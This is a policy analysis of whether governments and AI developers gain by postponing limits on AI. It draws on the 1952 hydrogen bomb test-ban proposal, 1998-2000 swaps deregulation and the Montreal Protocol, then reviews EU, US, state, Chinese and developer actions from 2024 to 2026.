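In April 1952 the US State Department appointed a panel of consultants on disarmament, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb. Its members included Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, and Allen Dulles of the CIA (State Department, *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament*, 1952). The United States was then preparing to carry out the first test of a thermonuclear device, the basis of the hydrogen bomb, on 1 November. The panel proposed to postpone the test and seek an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test such a device.

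Such a ban would not have needed inspectors on Soviet soil, because each country could detect the other's explosions from a distance. The panel argued that an American test would spur the Soviet programme and prove that the weapon was possible. It also thought the United States could safely wait, since it had far more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union.

The government feared that the Soviet Union would develop the hydrogen bomb first. An official letter in the State Department's published hydrogen bomb papers calls that prospect "disastrous". Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, objected that the Soviets would use a ban to catch up and then break it, and he doubted that violations could always be detected from a distance. The government also rejected a new approach because it was content with the existing one. A memorandum in the department's *Agreed Concepts Regarding Atomic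 Weapons* (1952) describes the American position on disarmament as unusually favourable compared with the Soviet one. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, and Robert Lovett, the Secretary of Defense, dismissed the panel's proposal in October, and the test took place on schedule.

President Truman had made the main decision earlier, in a seven-minute meeting with his advisers in January 1950. McGeorge Bundy, who had been the panel's secretary, reconstructed it in an essay for The New York Review of Books. Truman asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. His advisers said yes, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice".

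Truman's reasoning, like the usual defence of racing to build AGI, assumed that the rival would go ahead. Bundy thinks he was right on that assumption. But Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, who sat on the government's scientific advisory committee, had suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb, and had noted that a test would probably be detectable. Nobody developed the idea into a proposal or put it to Truman, so he chose between building the bomb and giving it up unilaterally.

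Restraint may also have done less harm than officials believed. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered what would have happened if the United States had started its programme only after the Soviet test of August 1953. He calculated that, in the worst plausible case, the United States would have matched its actual 1952 test in April 1956, about five months after the Soviet Union first dropped a true hydrogen bomb from an aircraft. His Scientific American article, *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, calls the weapon's original opponents "basically correct". Bundy finds York persuasive on the technology but not on the politics, because a president who had held back alone would have suffered badly once the Soviets tested.

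The test ended the chance of a ban that would have taken effect before either country knew how to make the weapon work. The two governments did agree in 1963 to stop testing in the atmosphere, but by then each had a large stock of hydrogen bombs, which the treaty did not limit.

Historians disagree about whether a ban was possible. Bundy believed that the two countries may have missed a great opportunity. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thinks it unlikely that Stalin would have accepted any ban, and the Soviet programme was advancing independently. Nobody asked the Soviet government, so American records can't settle the question. If Holloway is right, the United States at best preferred mutual restraint to racing alone, as in an assurance game, but faced a rival that would have raced anyway.

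This history clearly supports only one of the four mechanisms, the one about concentrated interests, and in an unusual form. A senator, several eminent physicists and the Joint Chiefs of Staff pushed for the bomb, while Bundy writes that "There was no lobby at all for a test ban." By 1952 the proposal had even fewer supporters, because some of the bomb's opponents had left office and others had changed their minds. Secrecy also kept the public from organising, since people didn't know in 1949 that there was a decision to make.

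### Derivatives, 1998 to 2000

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. Some derivatives trade on public exchanges, while banks and companies negotiate others privately, or "over the counter". Swaps, one class of these private contracts, grew quickly in the 1990s. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American agency that regulates futures, exempted most swaps from its rules in 1993.

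In May 1998 the agency, chaired by Brooksley Born, published a concept release, a document used to gather comments before proposing rules. The agency asked whether the market had changed enough to need new rules on matters such as disclosure, capital and central clearing. The same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission chairman Arthur Levitt issued a joint statement expressing "grave concerns" about the release.

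The first of their two fears was legal. Under American law at the time, a futures contract made outside an exchange was generally void. If the CFTC's questions implied that swaps were futures, the losing side of a contract might refuse to pay. The Bank for International Settlements put the face value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide at about $72 trillion in June 1998. The market had grown so large under an exemption that even a question about its legal status looked dangerous. This resembles "too big to ban", although nobody seems to have planned it.

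The second fear was foreign competition. Opponents of new rules warned that dealers would take their business to London. The warning had some basis, since some trading in commodity swaps had moved abroad after an earlier CFTC inquiry in 1987. But London was already the largest centre for over-the-counter derivatives in 1998 and remained so after the United States deregulated, so American rules can't have been the main reason for its lead.

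In September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held derivatives with a face value of more than $1 trillion, nearly collapsed. Fourteen banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion at a meeting that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had arranged. The next month Congress barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps until the following March. Born left in 1999, and that November an official working group that included her successor, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission recommended excluding most swaps between large institutions from the CFTC's authority. It warned that legal uncertainty could drive the business offshore. Congress put the exclusion into law in the Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000. The House of Representatives had passed an earlier version by 377 votes to 4.

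So a postponement of a few months turned into a law that took away the power to regulate. The near-collapse of a large fund did not prevent this, although the findings of Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi suggest that a crisis makes reform more likely. One reason may be that the rescue worked. The banks bore the cost, the public hardly noticed, and officials could treat the episode as a lesson for lenders.

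By June 2008 the market's face value was more than nine times its 1998 level. That September the insurer American International Group (AIG), which had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities through credit default swaps, could not meet its obligations, and the Federal Reserve lent it up to $85 billion. AIG had run much of that business from London, but the loss still fell on the United States when the swaps failed. The American government had worried about losing swaps business to foreign centres, but a regulator that considers only that risk leaves out the losses its country can suffer from swaps run abroad.

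People still disagree about how much the 2000 act mattered. In 2011, the majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, called the act a key turning point on the way to the crisis. Three of the four dissenting members replied that credit bubbles had also appeared in European countries with different rules, so American deregulation could not be the main explanation. It is also unclear what Born's inquiry would have led to, since she had proposed no rule and the market for credit default swaps was still small in 1998. Bill Clinton, who signed the act, said in 2010 that his advisers had been wrong about derivatives and that he had been wrong to listen to them, but regret after a crisis is weak evidence of what a different law would have done.

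In 2009 the leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, agreed that standard derivatives should go through central clearing houses, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act gave the CFTC authority over most swaps. The industry was far larger than in 1998 and lobbied hard against the rules, but they passed anyway. The argument about London had also lost much of its force, because Britain had agreed to similar rules. Postponing the rules had not made them impossible to pass, but they came too late for the 2008 financial crisis, which they might have softened.

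### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and a few other countries did the same. The European Community, whose companies were large exporters, accepted only a 30% cut in aerosol use and a cap on production capacity.

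The United States then waited too. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) raised the idea of limiting other uses in 1980 but dropped it under the next administration. American producers said that further rules at home would let foreign competitors take their markets. European officials suspected that American companies wanted a treaty because they had substitutes ready, but DuPont, the largest producer, had stopped most of its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when it no longer expected new rules, and resumed it only in 1986. Postponement raised the apparent cost of a limit in a way that none of the four mechanisms describes, because without the prospect of a rule, DuPont had no reason to develop the products that would have made the rule cheap to follow.

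In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. British researchers had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, but its cause was still unknown during the negotiations. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, writes in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the delegates deliberately left the hole aside. They could act before the science was settled because they built revision into the treaty. In March 1988 a scientific panel found that ozone was declining over populated regions as well, and DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. The parties agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

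Unlike a country in an arms race, the United States stood to gain from restraint even if no other country joined it. The EPA estimated in 1988 that carrying out the protocol would cost the country $21 billion over the long run. The benefits, mainly from preventing skin cancers, would be $3,575 billion if every country took part and $1,363 billion if the United States acted alone. Acting alone would return about $65 for every dollar spent, which makes restraint dominant, as in the last of the payoff tables at the start of this report. Restraint would still be dominant if the agency had overestimated the benefits tenfold.

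Other countries had less to gain, and CFC factories could have moved to those that stayed out of the treaty. Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), argues that the treaty's trade measures solved this problem. Members had to stop buying CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries outside the treaty.

Suppose that each of 20 countries would suffer a net loss of 3 from cutting its own CFCs. Without trade measures, no country joins a treaty to cut them. Now suppose the treaty bans trade between members and non-members, and a country loses 0.5 for each trading partner it gives up. If all 19 others have joined, a country loses 9.5 by staying out and only 3 by joining. If just five others have joined, it loses 2.5 by staying out and 10 by joining, because joining ends its trade with the 14 countries still outside. Joining becomes the better choice once 13 others have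 joined. The ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but the countries still need a way to reach 13 members.

The Montreal Protocol took effect only after 11 countries that together accounted for two thirds of the world's CFC consumption had ratified it, so no country that ratified early risked being bound almost alone. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to pay for their conversion away from CFCs, which helped to bring in China and India. In 2009 it became the first treaty of its kind that every member of the United Nations had ratified.

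Scholars weigh these causes differently. Barrett stresses trade measures and Benedick stresses diplomacy and science, while others think DuPont expected to profit from replacing a cheap product with expensive ones. Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), doubts that ready substitutes explain the agreement, because most substitutes reached the market only after it. The effect of the trade measures is hard to judge because so many countries joined that members rarely had to apply them. Barrett's model predicts this outcome if the measures worked, but it could also have occurred because countries had other reasons to join.

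Waiting did harm here as well. CFCs stay in the air for decades, and the 2022 scientific assessment projected that the ozone layer over Antarctica would recover only around 2066. But the delay did not make the treaty harder to adopt, because the evidence improved faster than the industry's resistance grew between 1980 and 1987.

### Why the ozone treaty succeeded, and how much that can teach

The ozone treaty differed from the two failures in at least three ways that matter for AI. First, restraint benefited the leading country even if no other country joined it, while Truman and the financial regulators of 1998 both believed that acting alone would help a rival and achieve little. Second, the companies the treaty restricted could sell the replacement for CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, whereas swaps were a major source of profit for the large dealers, and part of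 that profit depended on privacy that new rules would have reduced. Third, the treaty made it costly for a country to take in business that left the restricted ones, so the fear of losing trade encouraged countries to join.

An AI agreement could copy the last of these more easily than the others. Countries that control the supply of advanced chips could sell them only to countries that accept the same limits, and a clause could keep the agreement from binding anyone until the main producers have joined. It is harder to imagine a substitute, which would have to be a safer kind of AI that delivered most of the commercial and military value of the dangerous kind. A developer that earns nearly all its income from its most capable models also could not give them up as easily as a company could drop a product that made up 2% of its business.

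A ban on thermonuclear tests would have been easier to verify than most proposed limits on AI, but governments still didn't try it. This suggests that monitoring technology may matter less than whether one side offers the other a conditional deal.

These comparisons can mislead, because all three cases are famous for how they ended. People remember the 1952 proposal as a missed chance, the 1998 inquiry as a warning that officials ignored, and Montreal as a triumph. Someone defending waiting could instead choose the early internet or the American rules on home taping. With only three cases that vary in so many ways, no one can tell which difference was decisive.

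Comparing cases within one policy area removes some of the differences between them. Europe did not follow the American ban on CFC sprays in 1978, but it joined a treaty with trade measures nine years later. This fits Barrett's account, although the ozone hole had appeared in the meantime and could also explain the change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which tried to limit greenhouse gases, had no comparable trade measures, and the United States never ratified it. Kyoto would also have cost far more than replacing CFCs, so the lack of trade measures is not the only possible explanation for its failure.

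A fairer test would first list every technology that a government considered limiting while it feared a rival, without looking at what happened next, and then count how often the limit became harder to pass. Even that sample would be biased in favour of waiting, because it could not include a postponement that ended in a catastrophe nobody survived. In all three of these histories, people were able to adopt some limit later, in 1963, 2010 and 1987.

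## What governments did between 2024 and 2026

If waiting were the dominant strategy, no government would put binding limits on its own AI companies before its rivals did, and a government that had done so by mistake would weaken or repeal the limits. In an assurance game, governments would copy each other, so a limit in one country would make limits elsewhere more likely.

Between 2024 and 2026, several governments adopted rules that put them at little disadvantage to rivals, and they did so without waiting for anyone else. No government capped how far or how fast its own developers could advance. Only limits that would weaken a government's position in a race can show whether waiting is the dominant strategy. A government may require developers to publish a safety plan even if a cap on computing power would put it at a serious disadvantage, because publishing a plan gives very little away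 to a rival.

### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when no other large economy was preparing a comparable law. The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and puts duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems. These include software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. During negotiations, legislators added duties for the developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots.

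In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the high-risk duties to later dates.

| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| The Act enters into force | August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on certain uses apply | February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 51 |
| The Commission can fine the developers of those models | August 2026 | 63 |
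| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | December 2027 (originally August 2026) | 79 (originally 63) |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products apply | August 2028 (originally August 2027) | 87 (originally 75) |

The Omnibus became law about eight months after the Commission proposed it, a fifth of the time the original Act took. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* calls the law's publication last-minute because it came nine days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

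According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the recitals (introductory paragraphs) to the Omnibus give two reasons for the postponement: harmonised standards were late, and member states were slow to set up national authorities. A company that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the law. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* likewise says the postponement should give companies time to get the standards before the duties begin.

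The European standards bodies had indeed missed their original deadline of April 2025, but unfinished standards explain only part of the postponement. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own specifications when standards are late. The Commission had also proposed that the duties start once it found the standards ready, and no later than the dates in the table. The legislators fixed those dates instead, so companies can plan for them, but the duties won't start sooner if the standards are ready sooner.

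The other official reason was competitiveness, as the Commission presented the Omnibus as part of a programme to make European business more competitive. The law firm Lewis Silkin, in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), lists a lighter regulatory burden among the Omnibus's aims. There are also signs of lobbying. AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026) reports that the legislators exempted AI in machinery from having to meet both the AI Act and the separate machinery rules after the German chancellor had pressed for it. A wiki is weak evidence of who influenced whom, but late standards would not explain the exemption, because they would justify only a later date for machinery.

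The postponement will have lasting effects because, according to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before the new date comes under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. An employer could therefore use recruitment software launched in November 2027 for years without the software ever having to meet those duties.

The rest of the Act stayed in force, and parts of it became stricter. In December 2026 the EU began to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or material showing child abuse. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers up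 to 3% of turnover (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The unit that evaluates the models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

The EU therefore moved first and then partly retreated. It postponed its rules on recruitment, credit and product safety but kept its rules for the most powerful models, which a government afraid of losing a race would loosen first. Its documents best support the explanation that technical preparations were incomplete and that the EU also wanted to save European businesses money.

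Europe also has few developers of the most capable models, so its rules for them mostly bind American companies. Europe loses little ground in a race by restraining other countries' developers, although those developers may release their products there later. The EU's example is therefore weak evidence about what the United States or China would do.

### Washington against the states

The US Congress has passed no general AI law, and the main dispute has been over preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strip it from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because some supporters of the ban joined the majority once it was certain to fail. Senator Ted Cruz,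 who had called for the country to beat China by innovating faster, voted to remove the ban.

The Trump administration then tried to block state AI laws without new legislation. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and denied certain federal broadband funds to states whose AI laws were "onerous". In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its author, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican, like the president.

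In June two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, offered a compromise that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for mandatory audits of the largest developers twice a year. Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reports in *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. In July the same two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would have stopped states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

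In November the Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, announced a version that would leave stricter state laws in force. Her party had just won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Some of those voters may have been thinking of electricity bills rather than dangerous models. Still, years of delay have not so far made a federal law harder to pass.

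### How far competition with China explains American policy

Officials and lobbyists often defended preemption and light regulation by pointing to China. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* collects many of their statements. Vice President Vance feared that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Defense Secretary Hegseth said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that an AI system may not do what its makers intend. The head of a technology trade association called the ten-year moratorium important in the race against China.

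Supporters of preemption also argued that companies would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, which doesn't depend on competition with China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions.

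The administration's chip policy fits poorly with the China argument. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, lobbied for months to sell to Chinese customers, and in December 2025 the administration agreed to let approved customers buy Nvidia's H200 chip. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. If computing power decides the race, as the case against slowing down usually assumes, these sales would have reduced the American lead.

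Defenders of the sales say this keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology. That could be a good strategy in a long commercial rivalry, but it makes less sense if the first country to build superintelligence wins everything. The administration can't consistently hold both views of the competition, and only the winner-take-all view would justify postponing safety rules.

The documents also show that the administration disliked regulation itself. When the White House released its agreement with AI companies in September 2026, Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Competition was the administration's main public argument, but lobbying better explains the chip sales, and ideology better explains why it opposed even rules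 that would hardly slow anyone. The Utah bill, for example, would have required the largest developers to write a plan and report their accidents, but not to stop training.

### The states that acted

California is home to most of the leading American developers, so it had the most to lose by driving them away. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, objecting that it singled out models for their size and cost regardless of how people would use them. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects employees who expose dangers. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after insisting on changes that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since required safety audits, and California has set up a process for validating auditors, according to Crowell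 & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

State lawmaking looks more like an assurance game than a dilemma in which everyone waits. California's law made the next state's law easier to comply with, because a developer that has written a safety plan for one state can send much the same plan to another. Utah's bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's. The threat of companies leaving was also weak, because a developer that moves its head office to Texas still wants Californian customers and so can't easily escape the law.

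In 2024 Colorado passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, but it later retreated. The state postponed the law once and replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect. By then the AI company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued, though no court had ruled. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the replacement dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

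Several causes could explain this. Competition with other states played some part, since Governor Jared Polis had worried about the effect on innovation when he signed the original law and would have preferred a federal one. But the lawsuits and the federal threat to funding were separate from that competition. Colorado's law also covered thousands of businesses that only use AI, while California's covers a handful of large developers, so many more companies had a reason to fight Colorado's.

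Lobbying did not always work. In Connecticut, the CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in committee and then asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. Fiefia, whose bill the White House had helped to stop, later beat a sitting senator in his party's primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI, not just for systems far beyond human ability. Each company promised four things:

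- to monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous abilities, for example in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to stop them from breaking into other systems
- to give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- to have an independent outsider assess the controls as well
- to put an independent committee of its board in charge of the whole arrangement

Trump described this approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring. The Accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and creates no legal duties. It names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and leaves the companies to work out standards in regular meetings. Each company can thus choose an auditor and a test that suit it. Gan expects the Accord to leave the race unchanged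 because it sets no limit on speed.

The signatories wrote that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring point out that President Biden had obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies in July and September 2023. The federal government was therefore still relying on promises three years later, when the models were far more powerful.

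The most likely reason there was no federal law here is that the administration didn't want to regulate. A lack of technical readiness can't explain it, because the companies said they could carry out all four steps and Congress had a bill with similar contents. Competition is also a poor explanation, because a law requiring what the companies had already promised would have put them at little disadvantage against Chinese rivals.

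In October Trump also created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. If its members use that time to learn about the dangers, this is a small example of waiting to make a better decision. However, the government doesn't have to act on the report.

### Britain waits for America

The British government announced in the King's Speech of July 2024 that it would seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful AI models. By the end of 2026 it had not introduced a bill.

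In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared that regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. This is the clearest case of one government waiting because another is. It suggests that waiting was Britain's best response to American policy, not that Britain would have waited whatever the United States did. Governments of small markets have more reason to think this way, because developers can do without British customers more easily than European or American ones.

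A domestic dispute over copyright also contributed to the delay. In mid-2025, while musicians, writers and publishers were fighting AI companies over the use of their work for training, ministers decided to prepare a wider bill that would also cover copyright. The rules for the most powerful models had to wait, although they had little to do with the dispute. The dispute resembles the war of attrition in Alesina and Drazen's model, in which everyone expects a settlement but nobody wants to bear the burden of it.

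In February 2026 Britain, the United States, the EU and China signed the New Delhi Declaration on AI, along with dozens of other countries. The declaration is not binding, and MeriTalk describes it as a sign of a shift towards voluntary safety measures.

### China regulates what the public sees

China has adopted binding AI rules while competing with the United States. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. A company that offers a chatbot to the public must keep illegal content out of the chatbot's answers. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

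These rules show that a government can regulate AI companies without waiting for its rival, but they provide little evidence about whether it would slow those companies down. The 2023 rules don't apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so China controls the products and leaves research fairly free. The Communist Party also has its own reasons to control what chatbots tell people, and these would be just as strong if the United States had no AI industry. Imposing content rules may therefore be its dominant strategy.

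China has also waited to pass a general AI law. The government listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but its 2025 plan referred only vaguely to legislation for the healthy development of AI. The plans give no reason for the change, which could have resulted from competition, disagreement among ministries or a preference for narrower rules.

### What the United States and China have agreed

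When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI".

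Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, and that he expected the two sides to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release. He also expected the competition to continue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the details of the incident channel were still unsettled, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The next day Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement in 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

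None of this limits what either country may develop, and neither government has said how the other could check that it keeps its word. The exchange on testing might still help, because shared test results could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together, which monitoring alone can't do.

Trump's public remarks raise doubt about whether the United States wants a joint limit. In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, each government should welcome a limit that binds both. But Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In September he had written of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China wanted the same, according to The Korea Times's *Trump hails 'truly great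 friendship' with Xi* (2026).

If he meant this, the two countries may be in a game called deadlock. Take the prisoner's dilemma from the first payoff table and swap two of its results, so that each government gets 3 if both wait and 1 if both constrain AI:

| | B constrains now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A constrains now | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |
| A waits | 4, 0 | 3, 3 |

Waiting is still the dominant strategy, but both governments would now rather both wait than both show restraint. Inspectors would make no difference, and neither government would sign an enforceable treaty, because each would be worse off under it. Only a different view of the danger or the benefits could change what they do.

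Trump may not have meant it so broadly. A government can reject a global regulator and still accept a deal with one rival, and it may dismiss joint limits only because it thinks nobody could enforce them. Leaders also play down their interest in a deal before they negotiate. Xi sounded keener. In Shenzhen he asked for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, but he too proposed no limit on development. Neither government has offered a specific limit with inspections, which would be better evidence of its intentions than any of these statements.

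### Critics who deny that there is a race to win

*The AI Race Isn’t Real* rejects the premise behind most of these American decisions, which is that the two countries are in a race that must be won at all costs. It argues that this is wrong both as a description of what they are doing and as a guide to what they should do.

The United States and China lead in different things, which is some evidence that they are not in a race with a single finishing line. According to figures from the magazine Fortune, cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), the United States has 74% of the world's computing power and the better models for the hardest tasks. Chinese models can do about three quarters of the engineering tasks that one measurement company tracks, at about a fifth of the price. They also made up 41% of downloads in 2025 on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. Under these conditions,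 both countries could keep benefiting from AI for decades, as they do from cars or medicines. In Washington, Xi similarly described the competition as a race in which each side keeps catching up with the other, not a fight that one of them wins.

The weak point of this argument is that it describes the present. Market shares from 2025 would not matter much if AI began to improve itself quickly. Xi also has a reason to calm American fears, since he wants the United States to loosen its chip restrictions. So the critics are probably right about ordinary commercial AI, but nobody can yet say whether they are right about superintelligence. Most of the rules that governments postponed in these years concern ordinary AI or require only information, and fear of losing a decisive race was a poor reason to postpone those rules.

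### How long a law takes

How late legislators can start depends on how much time they need. This table shows the time from the first public version of a rule to the date it applies.

| Rule | First version | Applies from | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules for generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| New York's RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 |
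| EU duties for general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 |

China was fast because a group of government agencies wrote the rules without a vote in the legislature. California's figure understates how long it took, because SB 53 built on the debate over SB 1047. Counting from that earlier bill, the total is 23 months. The EU's figure is for a far larger law that 27 countries had to negotiate. The first version had no duties for general-purpose models, and the long negotiation gave legislators time to add them after ChatGPT appeared. But if the computing power used in training doubles every six months, it grows about ninetyfold in the 39 months between the Commission's proposal and the Act's entry into force.

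In Gan's example, the takeoff lasts 18 months. A legislature that started on the first day and worked at California's speed would have a rule in force six months before the takeoff ended. At New York's speed, the rule would take effect four months after it ended. The three-year freeze on state laws in the June draft would have lasted twice as long as the takeoff. At a debate in Washington in December 2026, Fiefia objected to such a freeze, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

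A government that already has powers over developers can act much faster than one that still needs a law. The European Commission can investigate a new model under the existing AI Act, if its small staff can handle the work. The US Congress would have to start again, because unpassed bills, including the FRONTIER Act, lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

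## What AI developers did when restraint was costly

Where no law limits how fast a company may develop AI, the company decides when to stop. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that developers' safety policies share. A company gives up nothing by promising to halt until it has a model dangerous enough to trigger the promise. In 2026 several companies reached that point or came close, and their actions then are better evidence of their payoffs than their promises were.

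### Anthropic withdraws its pledge to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The pledge always had an exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

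In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced this pledge. Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. According to Futurism, he added that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

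Anthropic had promised to stop alone and withdrew the promise because of what rivals might do. This is the best evidence from any developer that waiting for rivals is the better choice. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it acted on a forecast. Kaplan's first remark is also stronger than the models support. In Gan's model, one company's restraint still lowers the risk of catastrophe, though by much less than a common rule does.

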